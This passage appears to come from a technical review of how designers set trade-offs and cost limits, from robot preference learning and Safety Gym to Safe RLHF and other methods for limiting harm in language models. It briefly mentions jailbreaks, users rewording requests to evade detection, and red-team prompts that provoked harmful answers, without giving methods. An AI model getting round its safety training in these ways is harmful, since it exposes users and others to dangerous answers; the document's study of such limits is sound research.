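Another approach is to show people two robot movements and ask which they prefer, instead of asking for numbers. Each answer narrows the range of weights. On the rescue map, someone who picks route C over route B presumably thinks a fire zone is worse than two blocks of travel. Asking next about a four-block detour for each fire zone avoided would narrow the range again. People make mistakes, so the software treats each answer as evidence rather than proof, and it assigns mistakes a higher probability when the two movements score nearly the same. It then looks for the pair of movements whose comparison should narrow the range most.

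*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also varies the surroundings, for instance by changing the road surface, to make the comparisons more informative. In its study, 25 participants answered six questions per task. The learned weights were then used to score movements, and these scores had a median correlation with the correct scores of 0.97 for a robot arm and 0.78 for a delivery robot. Correct scores existed only because the researchers had told participants to prefer that the arm not pass over electronics and that the delivery robot avoid asphalt. The study shows that people can pass on a preference somebody has given them, which is easier than working out their own.

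In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) assigned goals in the same way to 12 participants, who taught a robot arm to carry coffee past a laptop and a person. Naming the goal that earlier teaching had left unclear made the questions easier to answer and the learned weights more accurate. One participant still wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" that goal over the others, which is what a trade-off has to specify.

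When people teach a robot their own tastes, there is no correct answer to check its learning against. In *Improving through Interaction* (2026), participants ranked a robot's movements, three at a time, as it handed them a cup or gestured to show happiness. The researchers had to rely on asking participants whether the robot seemed to adapt.

Someone must still choose the trade-offs when the comparisons are automated. In *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model compares the movements of a four-legged robot on one criterion at a time, but the scores must still be combined into one. The method in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) learns from comparisons made under stated weights, so it takes the trade-off as an input.

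### Stating targets and limits

People can also describe the outcome they want. In *Online Pareto-Optimal Decision-Making for Complex Tasks using Active Inference*, Amorese, Wakayama and colleagues (2024) let the user of a dishwashing robot specify a preferred combination of time and breakage risk, plus a spread around it. A restaurant might ask for speed on a busy night. With a wide spread, the robot can try other combinations.

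In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) ask people for two numbers per objective, a target and a limit never to cross. The computer shows a few options, the person adjusts one number, and the process repeats. In a trial, 21 online participants used this method to choose magazine covers that balanced realism against vivid colour. They rated it more expressive than comparing pairs (4.25 against 3.20 out of 5) but also more effort (3.75 against 2.75). The extra effort seems acceptable for a safety limit, because people rarely set one.

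### Choices about serious harm

Of all this work, a second trial by Chen, Truong and colleagues deals with the most serious potential harm, in planning brachytherapy, a form of radiotherapy, for cervical cancer. The radiation that treats the tumour also reaches healthy organs such as the bladder. A clinician might aim to cover 95% of the tumour and refuse to go below 90%, while keeping the bladder's dose under 601 centigrays. One expert used the method to replan treatment for three past patients. For one of them, the expert found a plan with 96.0% coverage and a bladder dose of 436.2 centigrays, better on both measures than the approved plan's 95.6% and 457.8 centigrays. The best plan the expert found by comparing pairs had 89.0% coverage and a bladder dose of 556.3 centigrays.

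No patient received these plans. Stating limits made the search more effective, but the new plan was better on both counts, so the expert did not have to give up one for the other. We therefore learn little from the trial about how the expert would weigh bladder damage against leaving part of the tumour untreated.

None of the other studies had people make choices with serious harm really at stake. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025), drivers made only hypothetical choices between avoiding a possible collision and saving time. Making the stakes real is difficult in practice. Merker and colleagues showed their movements in simulation because a real arm that tries out arbitrary movements is dangerous. A filter could remove the dangerous movements, but people would then see only acceptable behaviour, and weights learned from such data give too high a rating to behaviour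 people would reject.

Milder experiments suggest that an average may poorly describe what people want when they feel at risk. In *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a robot disturb people's reaching movements with a probability between 10% and 90%. Some participants adjusted their effort to the probability, while others guarded against the disturbance however unlikely it was. A weight on the expected disturbance would predict less effort at 10% than at 90%, so it does not fit the second group.

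In *Integrating Perceptions* (2025), people who interacted with a robot tolerated it at closer range than bystanders did. A safety distance based only on the users' answers could therefore be too short for bystanders.

Researchers who need a risk limit often pick one themselves. For example, *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) studies robots that move among people, where the harm would be a collision. The researchers set the risk threshold at 0.01 for every experiment.

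## Simulated robots that learn under a cost limit

The program that planned the rescue robot's route was given every square, action and probability. Nobody can write such a list for a robot with legs or motors in a cluttered room. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards, and gradually does more of what worked. Because the program isn't given the probabilities, it estimates an expected total by running its current policy many times and averaging the results.

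*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed writing safety requirements for reinforcement learners as a constrained MDP, in which the learner maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost within a bound. The paper introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for testing whether learners can do this.

### The tasks and the limit of 25

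Safety Gym has three robots. Point slides and turns on a flat floor, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of goals. The obstacles are hazard circles on the floor, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random before every run, so a robot can't succeed by memorising a path.

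Each run, or episode, lasts 1,000 steps. A step costs 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. The average total per episode must not exceed 25, which is one unsafe step in 40. Every unsafe step costs the same, so hitting a gremlin counts the same as nudging a vase, and standing in a hazard circle for 25 steps counts the same as 25 separate collisions.

The software does not come with a limit, because Ray and colleagues think the system's human designer should choose it. They used a limit of 25 for every robot and task in their own experiments. In 2023 a group led by Jiaming Ji released a successor, Safety Gymnasium, which adds tasks such as running without breaking a speed limit. Researchers were still using 25 in 2026. Sharing a limit makes it easier to compare methods. But because no one gets hurt in a simulation, nobody has had to defend the most widely used limit in this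 field to a person at risk from it.

### Why a limit and not a penalty

A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty for each unsafe step. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out beforehand which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If it is too small, the robot learns to behave dangerously, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. OpenAI's post announcing the release, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fares are high enough, driving recklessly is profitable despite the fines. With a limit, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the program adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

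Someone who sets the cost limit at 25 instead of 5 has chosen a trade-off between safety and performance, but won't know how that choice affects performance until training is over.

The 2019 paper also argues that a separate cost is easier to reuse. A rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another. The paper further argues that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. If so, it would be a strength of bounds that they give no credit for doing better than the limit, though this seems like a weakness. A saturation point is plausible for motor wear, but for injuries it is hard to see where it could be, other than zero.

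Critics say this approach only moves the problem, since a designer who leaves a danger out of the cost will get an unsafe robot. Ray and colleagues reply that a program can learn costs from human judgements, just as it can learn rewards. This may reduce omissions but won't prevent them all.

### How the learner finds the penalty

The standard method treats the penalty as one more thing to learn. It uses two formulas, in which λ is the penalty per unit of cost, or Lagrange multiplier:

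`score = average reward − λ × (average cost − 25)`

`new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (average cost − 25))`

Training repeats three steps:

1. The robot runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the program averages the reward and the cost.
2. The program changes the policy slightly to raise the score.
3. If the average cost was above 25, λ rises. If it was below, λ falls, though never below zero.

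Developers of language models use the same rule, with text in place of movement.

In an invented example, a robot spends 100 steps per episode in hazards if there is no penalty. Each 0.01 added to λ makes one more of those steps worth avoiding, so the robot's best policy has a cost of 100 − 100λ. The step size for updating λ is 0.005. The table compares a policy that adapts to each new λ at once with one that adapts one round late.

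| Round | λ (adapts at once) | Cost | λ (adapts late) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 62.5 | 0.38 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 43.8 | 0.75 | 62.5 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 34.4 | 0.94 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 29.7 | 0.94 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 27.3 | 0.84 | 6.3 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 26.2 | 0.75 | 15.6 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 25.6 | 0.70 | 25 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 25.3 | 0.70 | 29.7 |

In both cases λ ends up at 0.75, which means that allowing one more step in a hazard would add 0.75 points of reward. But the late learner is far more cautious than necessary in rounds 5 and 6, so λ falls, and by round 9 the learner is over the limit again.

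Real learners also react late, because each round of training changes the policy only slightly. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) reduces the resulting swings in cost with an extra penalty that applies only while the robot is over the limit. The penalty is larger when the cost responds less to changes in the policy.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and others published in 2017, applies the cost limit directly at each update instead of slowly learning a multiplier. It considers only policies close to the current one and, among those whose estimated cost is within the limit, picks the one with the highest estimated reward. If no nearby policy qualifies, it takes a recovery step, which reduces the cost as much as possible and ignores the reward. It stays close to the current policy because its data come only from that policy, and its estimates for very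 different ones would be poor. In theory, this restricts how far any single update can exceed the cost limit, but the theory doesn't account for errors in the estimates.

### Results in 2019 and in 2026

The table gives the original results, averaged over Safety Gym's 18 tasks with unsafe objects. PPO and TRPO are two ordinary learning algorithms. The results are scaled so that PPO without a limit equals 1.

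| Method | Reward | Cost in excess of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The multiplier brought the cost down almost to the limit but reduced the reward by two thirds or more. On the Doggo tasks, PPO with a multiplier scored 0.0 and TRPO with one scored 0.05, although both could make the robot walk when there was no limit. CPO kept most of its reward but broke the limit, which contradicted the 2017 results, even though Achiam was an author of both papers. Ray and colleagues attribute the violations to approximation errors. They trained each method only three times per task and tuned the settings by hand, so the exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern.

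In 2026, Belouadah and colleagues compared twelve methods on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, again with a cost limit of 25. When the Point robot had to reach goals, PPO with a multiplier earned a reward of 21.8 at a cost of 22.0, CPO 22.6 at 26.9, and the new method, CSPO, 23.8 at 23.7. CPO is no longer far from the limit on this task. CSPO's average cost was below 25 on all nine tasks, while PPO with a multiplier exceeded the limit on four, usually by a little. Some tasks remain hard, such as pressing buttons with the Car robot, where CSPO's reward was only 0.7, compared with 10.2 for Point.

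On the four tasks that involve moving around a room, CSPO's average cost was between 23.4 and 24.4. This is just under the limit, as one would expect when the robots get no extra reward for reducing the cost further.

A designer who sees such results and would prefer a limit of 10 normally has to train the robot again. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use recorded runs to train a single policy that takes the limit as an input, so an operator can change the limit after training. Their analysis shows that setting high reward and low cost as targets for such a policy can fail when few of the recorded runs achieve both. They add a learned penalty to counter this, but examples are likely to be scarce when the limit is strict.

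### What an average of 25 permits

Suppose a steady policy takes exactly 25 unsafe steps in every episode. An erratic policy takes none in 39 out of 40 episodes, but all 1,000 of its steps in the other episode are unsafe. Both average 25 unsafe steps per episode and meet the limit. If the erratic policy earned slightly more reward, the learner would choose it.

An average limit also lets the robot offset many unsafe steps in one situation with few in another. If half of its episodes take place in empty rooms, where it takes no unsafe steps, it can average 50 in busy rooms, twice the limit, and still comply. The learner will do this even if it could have kept to 25 in the busy rooms, provided that unsafe steps earn more reward there than in empty ones. The people in the busy rooms then bear all the risk, but whoever approved the limit would see the same average either way. A separate limit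 for each kind of room would prevent this, but only if the designer thought of the distinction beforehand.

### Limits on the worst runs

Several alternatives limit the tail risk, the harm in the worst small fraction of runs:

- **A probability bound** limits how often the total cost may pass some level. An example is "above 100 in at most 2% of episodes".
- **Value at risk** is the level that the cost exceeds in no more than a chosen fraction of episodes. Limiting it is another way to write a probability bound.
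- **Conditional value at risk** is the average cost in the worst fraction of episodes.

They give very different verdicts on the two policies.

| Measure | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 25 | 25 |
| Chance of a cost above 100 | 0% | 2.5% |
| Value at risk, 5% | 25 | 0 |
| Value at risk, 2% | 25 | 1,000 |
| Conditional value at risk, 5% | 25 | 500 |
| Conditional value at risk, 2% | 25 | 1,000 |

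At 5%, value at risk makes the erratic policy look safer because its disasters are too rare to affect the measure. A probability bound has a similar flaw, since it doesn't limit how bad disasters can be once they are rare enough to be allowed. Conditional value at risk does account for their size. For all of these measures, someone has to choose the fraction and justify it.

Rare events are also hard to learn from. If the worst 2% matter, a batch of 500 episodes contains only ten that count, so the estimates jump about from one batch to the next. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, get around this with an inequality that needs only the mean and the variance of the cost, which every episode helps to estimate. For any level above the mean, Cantelli's inequality states:

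`chance of reaching the level ≤ variance / (variance + (level − mean)²)`

The erratic policy has a mean of 25 and a variance of 24,375. For a level of 100, the formula gives 24,375 / (24,375 + 75²), or 81%. The true chance is 2.5%, so the inequality greatly overestimates the risk, but it still identifies the policy as dangerous. For a policy with the same mean and a standard deviation of 10, the formula gives 1.7%, which would pass a 2% limit. The method, called Canary, builds this condition into CPO's updates.

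Tangri and Calliess tested it on three tasks with a 2% limit on the chance of passing a set cost, training each method 30 times. One task was a version of Point's journey to its goals:

| Method | Chance of passing the set cost | Training runs that met the 2% limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| CPO with a probability bound | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| CPO with conditional value at risk | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
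| Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |

Here Canary was no more reliable than conditional value at risk, and it earned less. It did better on the other two tasks, meeting the limit in 100% and 87% of training runs, compared with 0% and 53% for conditional value at risk. But its caution reduces its reward. On the first of those tasks, in which a four-legged robot must run without draining its battery, Canary's chance of exceeding the set cost was 0.2%, a tenth of the permitted 2%, and it earned a reward of 81. CPO earned 203 with a chance of 3.0%, only slightly too high. Canary's estimates also stay stable only if the share of episodes with any cost at all is larger than the permitted chance, so it suits battery use better than very rare crashes.

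Assuming that costs follow a bell curve would be less cautious and much more dangerous. On the battery task, it would have underestimated the chance of exceeding the limit by a factor of two million.

### A limit at every step

A stricter approach requires safety at each moment, so a robot cannot make up for an unsafe step with safe ones. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) have the designer define a safety margin for every state, such as the distance to an obstacle. The margin is negative when the robot has failed. The program estimates the smallest margin the robot will have from now on while a simulated opponent pushes it. That estimate caps the value the program gives to future reward, so actions that lead towards failure score badly however much reward they would bring.

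In tests on eleven tasks, the method's highest average cost was 0.03 per episode. A hopping robot earned a reward of 3,267 with the method and 1,170 with a safety filter that intervenes when an ordinary policy is about to act unsafely. A two-legged walker, however, earned less with the method (2,870) than under PPO with a multiplier (3,963), which had an average cost of 0.25.

The proof of safety applies to problems small enough to store in a table. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that it no longer holds strictly when a neural network makes the estimates. Their tasks were balancing, walking and keeping to a speed limit, and did not include crossing cluttered rooms. The method also assumes that the robot can observe the full state, but a robot often cannot see what is behind a pillar.

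### The case for a limit of zero

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) accepts positive cost limits for battery use or wear but rejects them for serious harm. It argues that when a cost stands for a catastrophe, the designer should require zero, and that a limit of 25 confuses this requirement with a setting that helps the training go well.

A cost limit of zero also removes the difference between limiting the average and limiting the tail, so the erratic policy fails it. Because costs are never negative, an average of exactly zero means that every run has zero cost, except for runs with zero probability.

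Existing methods do badly with this limit. The cost can never fall below zero, so λ can only rise, and a learner that becomes too cautious never recovers. CPO can fail when, for example, the only route to the reward passes through a junction where the robot still sometimes turns the wrong way. Its recovery step reduces the cost in the quickest way, which is to keep the robot away from the junction, so the robot never learns to turn correctly. SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed share (75% in the main tests) of the largest cost reduction available nearby, and uses the remaining freedom to improve the reward.

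Wagner and colleagues compared it with ten other methods on seven tasks, with the limit at zero for all of them. These are some of the results for Point's journey to its goals, in the version with the most obstacles:

| Method | Episodes with no unsafe step | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.5 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 79% | 0.1 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 47% | 2.8 |
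| CUP, another method | 15% | 7.2 |

A negative reward means that the robot moved away from its goals overall. SB-TRPO had fewer accidents than most of the other methods that did useful work, but about one in three of its episodes included an unsafe step. Its average cost was 18, so those episodes averaged about 56 unsafe steps each. This policy would still meet the customary limit of 25. On three easier tasks, SB-TRPO completed at least 98% of episodes without an unsafe step.

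With a cost limit of 15, the robots trained by the other methods became clearly less safe on the easier tasks and earned little more reward. On the harder tasks, they were less safe and earned modestly more. This is good evidence that a positive limit can reduce safety for little extra reward. It doesn't show that zero is the right limit for a machine that has to work among people, because such a machine may be able to guarantee zero only by staying parked. Choosing zero is also an extreme trade-off, since in theory SB-TRPO reaches the lowest achievable cost when zero is impossible, regardless of the effect on reward.

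The method still has a tuning parameter, the required share of the cost reduction. When Wagner and colleagues varied it between 60% and 90%, the trained robots traded reward for safety along a nearly straight line. In theory, every share below 100% eventually leads to the same result, but in practice whoever sets the share decides how many accidents the robot has. A setting of "75% of the largest available reduction" is also harder for an outsider to question than a limit of "25 unsafe steps". The researchers recommend adding further safeguards when the robot is in use.

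### Harm while the robot is learning

Safety Gym was originally built to study safety during training as well as after it. Ray and colleagues measured both the final policy's cost and the average cost per step over all of training. They warned that the learners they tested must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. For Point and Car, training took 10 million steps, far too many for a real robot that causes damage as it learns. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many later benchmark comparisons looked only at the final policy's reward and cost. Wagner and colleagues assume that training happens in simulation and do not address its safety.

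*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that aims to keep the robot within the cost limit from the first episode. The program maintains many models of how the robot might move, all consistent with the data so far, and uses only policies whose expected cost is within the limit in every model. As data accumulate, the models differ less, so the robot has more policies to choose from. The researchers used the method on both simulated and real robots. It needs a rough initial model and at least one policy already known to be safe, because without prior information there is no way to identify a safe first move. The limit still applies to average cost, so a policy like the erratic one could also qualify during training.

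## Language models trained to be helpful within a limit on harm

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, so developers can treat it as a controller. The state is the text so far, each action adds the next piece, and the model is the policy. Harm is difficult to measure because a simulator can count how often a robot hits a vase, but it cannot detect that an answer about medicines is dangerous. People have to judge the answers, and a program has to learn to predict their judgements, before developers can limit the average harm.

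*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for training a language model to be helpful within a limit on harm. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. But a single preference doesn't show when helpfulness and safety conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer (an example from the paper), a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer. Labellers who must pick one overall winner have to decide how to weigh the two, and each does so differently.

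### Two sets of labels and two scores

Dai and colleagues therefore asked labellers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The language model wrote three to six answers to each question. Labellers checked every answer against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers on each quality. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

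A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings and gives every answer a score. It uses a standard formula for comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model:

`chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))`

In the same way, a cost model learns which of two answers is more harmful. It also learns from the safe and unsafe marks, which the method treats as comparisons with an imaginary answer on the border between safe and unsafe. That answer has a cost of zero, so harmful answers should have positive costs and safe ones negative costs.

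Dai and colleagues first state the goal as the highest average reward with a cost of at most zero for every single answer. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, they replace it with an average:

`maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0`

The bound on the average cost is therefore −d. Later papers use d or τ for the bound itself. Training adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, as with the simulated robots, and another penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

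### What one unit of learned cost means

Safety Gym's limit of 25 meant 25 unsafe steps. A learned cost doesn't count anything. According to the formula, raising an answer's cost by one unit multiplies the odds that a labeller marks it as harmful by about 2.7:

| Cost of an answer | Chance that a labeller marks it harmful |
|---|---|
| −6 | 0.2% |
| −3 | 5% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 6 | 99.8% |

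The cost thus measures how reliably people would call an answer harmful, not how much damage it would do. A crude insult that everyone recognises as harmful could have a higher cost than an answer giving a subtly wrong dose of a medicine.

Negative costs also let safe answers offset harmful ones in the average. Suppose every answer from one model has a cost of −3, while another model's answers have a cost of −6 three quarters of the time and +6 otherwise. Both models average −3, but according to the table, labellers would mark about 5% of the first model's answers as harmful and about 25% of the second's. A limit of zero on the average cost rules out all harm by a robot, because a robot's cost cannot fall below zero, but it still allows a language model to give some harmful answers.

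The scale of the learned cost also shifts between rounds of training. Dai and colleagues trained the language model in three rounds, with a new cost model each time, and set the limit at 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. From the second round on, they penalised large scores when training the cost model, which pulls costs towards zero, so a cost of −3 need not mean the same in any two rounds. The average cost also depends on the mix of questions, which changed between rounds. A designer can look up how often vehicles collide before setting a limit on collisions, but no such record exists for learned cost. Dai and colleagues list the values 0 and −3 in an appendix, among training settings such as the learning rates.

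### Results in 2023

The starting model was Alpaca-7B, a small public model. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the researchers' own test questions fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also compared the models' answers in pairs. The resulting ratings imply that the final model would beat the original about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. The method covered only single questions and answers, not longer conversations.

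Before the second and third rounds, the researchers tried to provoke harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the training data. When they asked the first-round model for the ideal murder weapon, it refused but named several weapons while explaining its refusal.

Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should do just as well. Either the seven weights did not include that value, or adjusting the multiplier helped the training.

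### Confidence that the average is within the limit

Safe RLHF steers the average cost towards the limit but gives no assurance that the finished model meets it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some of the data aside and trains a candidate model on the rest, under a deliberately strict version of the limit. It then calculates an upper estimate of the candidate's average cost from the reserved data:

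`upper estimate = average cost + t × standard deviation / √(number of answers)`

The factor t depends on how much confidence the designer wants. If the upper estimate is above the limit, the program returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

For example, suppose the limit is 0, the average cost is −0.2, the standard deviation is 4 and the designer wants 90% confidence. With 1,000 test answers, the upper estimate is −0.04 and the model passes. With 250 answers, it is 0.13 and the same model fails, because there is too little evidence.

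The method guarantees that the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, which the designer chooses. Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials on Qwen2-1.5B with δ at 10% and a limit of 0, and none failed. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent trials would all succeed only about 4% of the time, so the result is reasonable support for the guarantee. But every candidate passed its test, so the trials did not show the method rejecting a bad model.

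In a single run on Llama-3.2-3B for each of five harm limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), HC-RLHF met all five. Safe RLHF met the first three but missed −9 and −12. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties.

The guarantee applies only to the average learned cost, and only while users ask the same kinds of questions as in the test data. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people may reword requests to evade detection. The paper's cost model learned from comparisons alone, without the safe and unsafe marks. Adding 5 to every cost would change no comparison, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. The paper still treats zero as the border of harm, so a limit of 0 has no fixed meaning, even though the statistics may be sound.

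### A fixed penalty and a cost between 0 and 1

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to the cost model itself. When labellers rank two harmless answers, they must rank one as more harmful, which raises its cost. Five answers to a question give ten comparisons but only five safe-or-unsafe marks, so the comparisons can outweigh the marks and give a safe answer a positive cost. They also find that Safe RLHF's cost model responds more to words than to meaning. For example, it classed an answer that told a novelist to call a locksmith as unsafe.

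Pandit and colleagues replace the cost model with a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels. Its output lies between 0 and 1, so costs can no longer be negative. The limit is also much easier to understand. If the classifier is well calibrated, an average cost of 0.05 means that about one answer in twenty is unsafe. The classifier agreed with human safety judgements about 92% of the time on a dataset the researchers built themselves.

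They also replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty on any excess over the limit:

`score = average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − limit)`

Unlike an ordinary weight, which penalises all cost, this penalty applies only to cost above the limit. In the invented robot example where the multiplier settled at 0.75, any fixed penalty above 0.75 per excess step would hold the robot at 25 steps, because going further would lose more than it gained.

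The certified claim is a theorem about the policy with the best score. That policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy that obeys the limit, and if λ is large enough, it exceeds the limit by no more than a chosen amount. The required λ is roughly the range of possible rewards divided by the permitted excess. If rewards vary by at most 10 points and the excess may be at most 0.01, λ must be about 1,000. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate penalty and don't account for the range of rewards. Training also may not find the policy with the best score, so the theorem doesn't apply to the models they trained. Despite its name, the method limits only an average.

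Human judges preferred the method's answers to those of earlier methods in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The result held for ordinary prompts and for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

### Limits applied when the model answers

All these methods change the language model, so a new limit means new training. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the model as it is. In the main version of their method, LARA, the model writes several answers to each question, and the program picks the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. An invented example shows how the choice depends on λ:

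| Answer to a risky question | Reward | Cost | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.6 | Score, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 4 | 3 | **4** | 2.2 | −2 |
| General explanation | 3 | −1 | 3 | **3.6** | 5 |
| Refusal | −1 | −4 | −1 | 1.4 | **7** |

The program needs only a small set of sample questions to find the right λ. The average cost falls steadily as λ rises, so the program can keep halving the range of possible values until the average cost meets the limit. The paper calls the resulting λ a "shadow price for harmfulness", which is the same as the price of the bound.

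LARA was tested on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. For the Llama model, the calibrated λ was 0.6. Smaller values let harm exceed the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness more than necessary. LARA did better than other methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF achieved the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness.

The theory applies when the program chooses between complete answers. LARA can also steer the text as the model writes it, but then λ is only a sensible setting, and there is no proof that the average cost meets the limit. Even for complete answers, the calibration may be wrong if real questions differ from the sample. LARA is attractive in practice because a hospital and a school could apply different limits to the same model. Whoever runs the service would choose the limit, but would still have to set it on the scale of a cost model that someone else had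 trained.

### Limits learned from labels

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) infer the safety limit from people's judgments instead of asking anyone for a number. People compare runs and mark each one safe or unsafe, and the program learns a cost function whose zero point separates the two groups.

The paper's main concern is that costs learned from comparisons underestimate rare disasters. Suppose three runs have true costs of 30, 40 and 400. Comparisons show that the third is the worst, but not that it is ten times as bad as the second, so the learned average can be far too low. Li and colleagues counter this by pushing the learned costs of unsafe runs further above zero. On a Safety Gymnasium task with a true limit of 20, the ordinary comparison method ended at an average cost of 27.0 and theirs at 18.5, with almost the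 same reward. But a computer with access to the true costs supplied the comparisons, so the test shows only that the method can recover a limit from consistent answers. Real labellers are less consistent, and when the researchers made 30% of the labels wrong on this task, the advantage disappeared.

The paper proves that training settles on a locally best policy under standard assumptions, but it does not guarantee that the learned limit matches the one people intended.

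Li and colleagues also tried the method on a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, using the data from Safe RLHF. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model:

| Training method | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 72.5% | 60.7% | 2.78 | −0.57 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | 4.05 | −2.97 |
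| Li and colleagues | 80.7% | 82.1% | 4.22 | −3.03 |

A designer who doesn't trust any single learned cost can train against a range of them instead. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the policy whose worst performance across a chosen range of objectives is as good as possible.

### Whether helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

Surprisingly, the first row of the table shows that training for helpfulness alone, with no cost model, produced more harmless answers than the starting model in 60.7% of comparisons. Li and colleagues conclude that helpfulness and harmlessness tend to go together in text, unlike speed and collision avoidance in robotics.

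The judge may account for part of this. When Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for separately trained reward and cost models. An AI judge may therefore rate a well-written answer higher on both. Gemini could have done the same in Li's experiment, although nobody has checked.

The table also suggests that the model trained only for helpfulness could have improved a lot. Adding a limit can never raise the highest achievable reward, yet Safe RLHF earned 4.05 and the model without a limit earned 2.78. The model without a limit must have been well short of the Pareto front, and a model has to trade one goal against the other only when it is at the front.

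Other evidence suggests that helpfulness and safety conflict. In LARA's tests, picking answers for helpfulness alone produced highly harmful ones, as measured by the learned cost. Results from *BeaverTails* (2023), a public dataset of answers with separate labels for helpfulness and harm, fall in between, with no significant correlation between the helpfulness score and the safety label. A plausible explanation is that most questions involve no trade-off (a better recipe isn't more dangerous), while a minority involve a severe one. An average over all questions is a poor measure of the conflict in that minority.

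The formula works whether or not the two goals conflict. If training for helpfulness keeps the cost within the limit, the multiplier falls to zero and the limit has no effect. In Li's experiment, the model trained only for helpfulness had an average cost of −0.57, so it would have met a limit of 0 but not one of −3. Whether the goals conflict in practice therefore depends partly on the limit the researchers choose.

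### Who chose

In Safe RLHF, 70 labellers judged the answers. A data company recruited them from about 200 candidates, and to qualify they had to match the researchers' judgements at least 90% of the time. The researchers then checked at least a tenth of each batch and accepted it only if they agreed with 90% of the labels. The labellers earned an average of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, about twice the local average or a little more. The instructions and checks kept the labellers' judgements close to the researchers' idea of harm.

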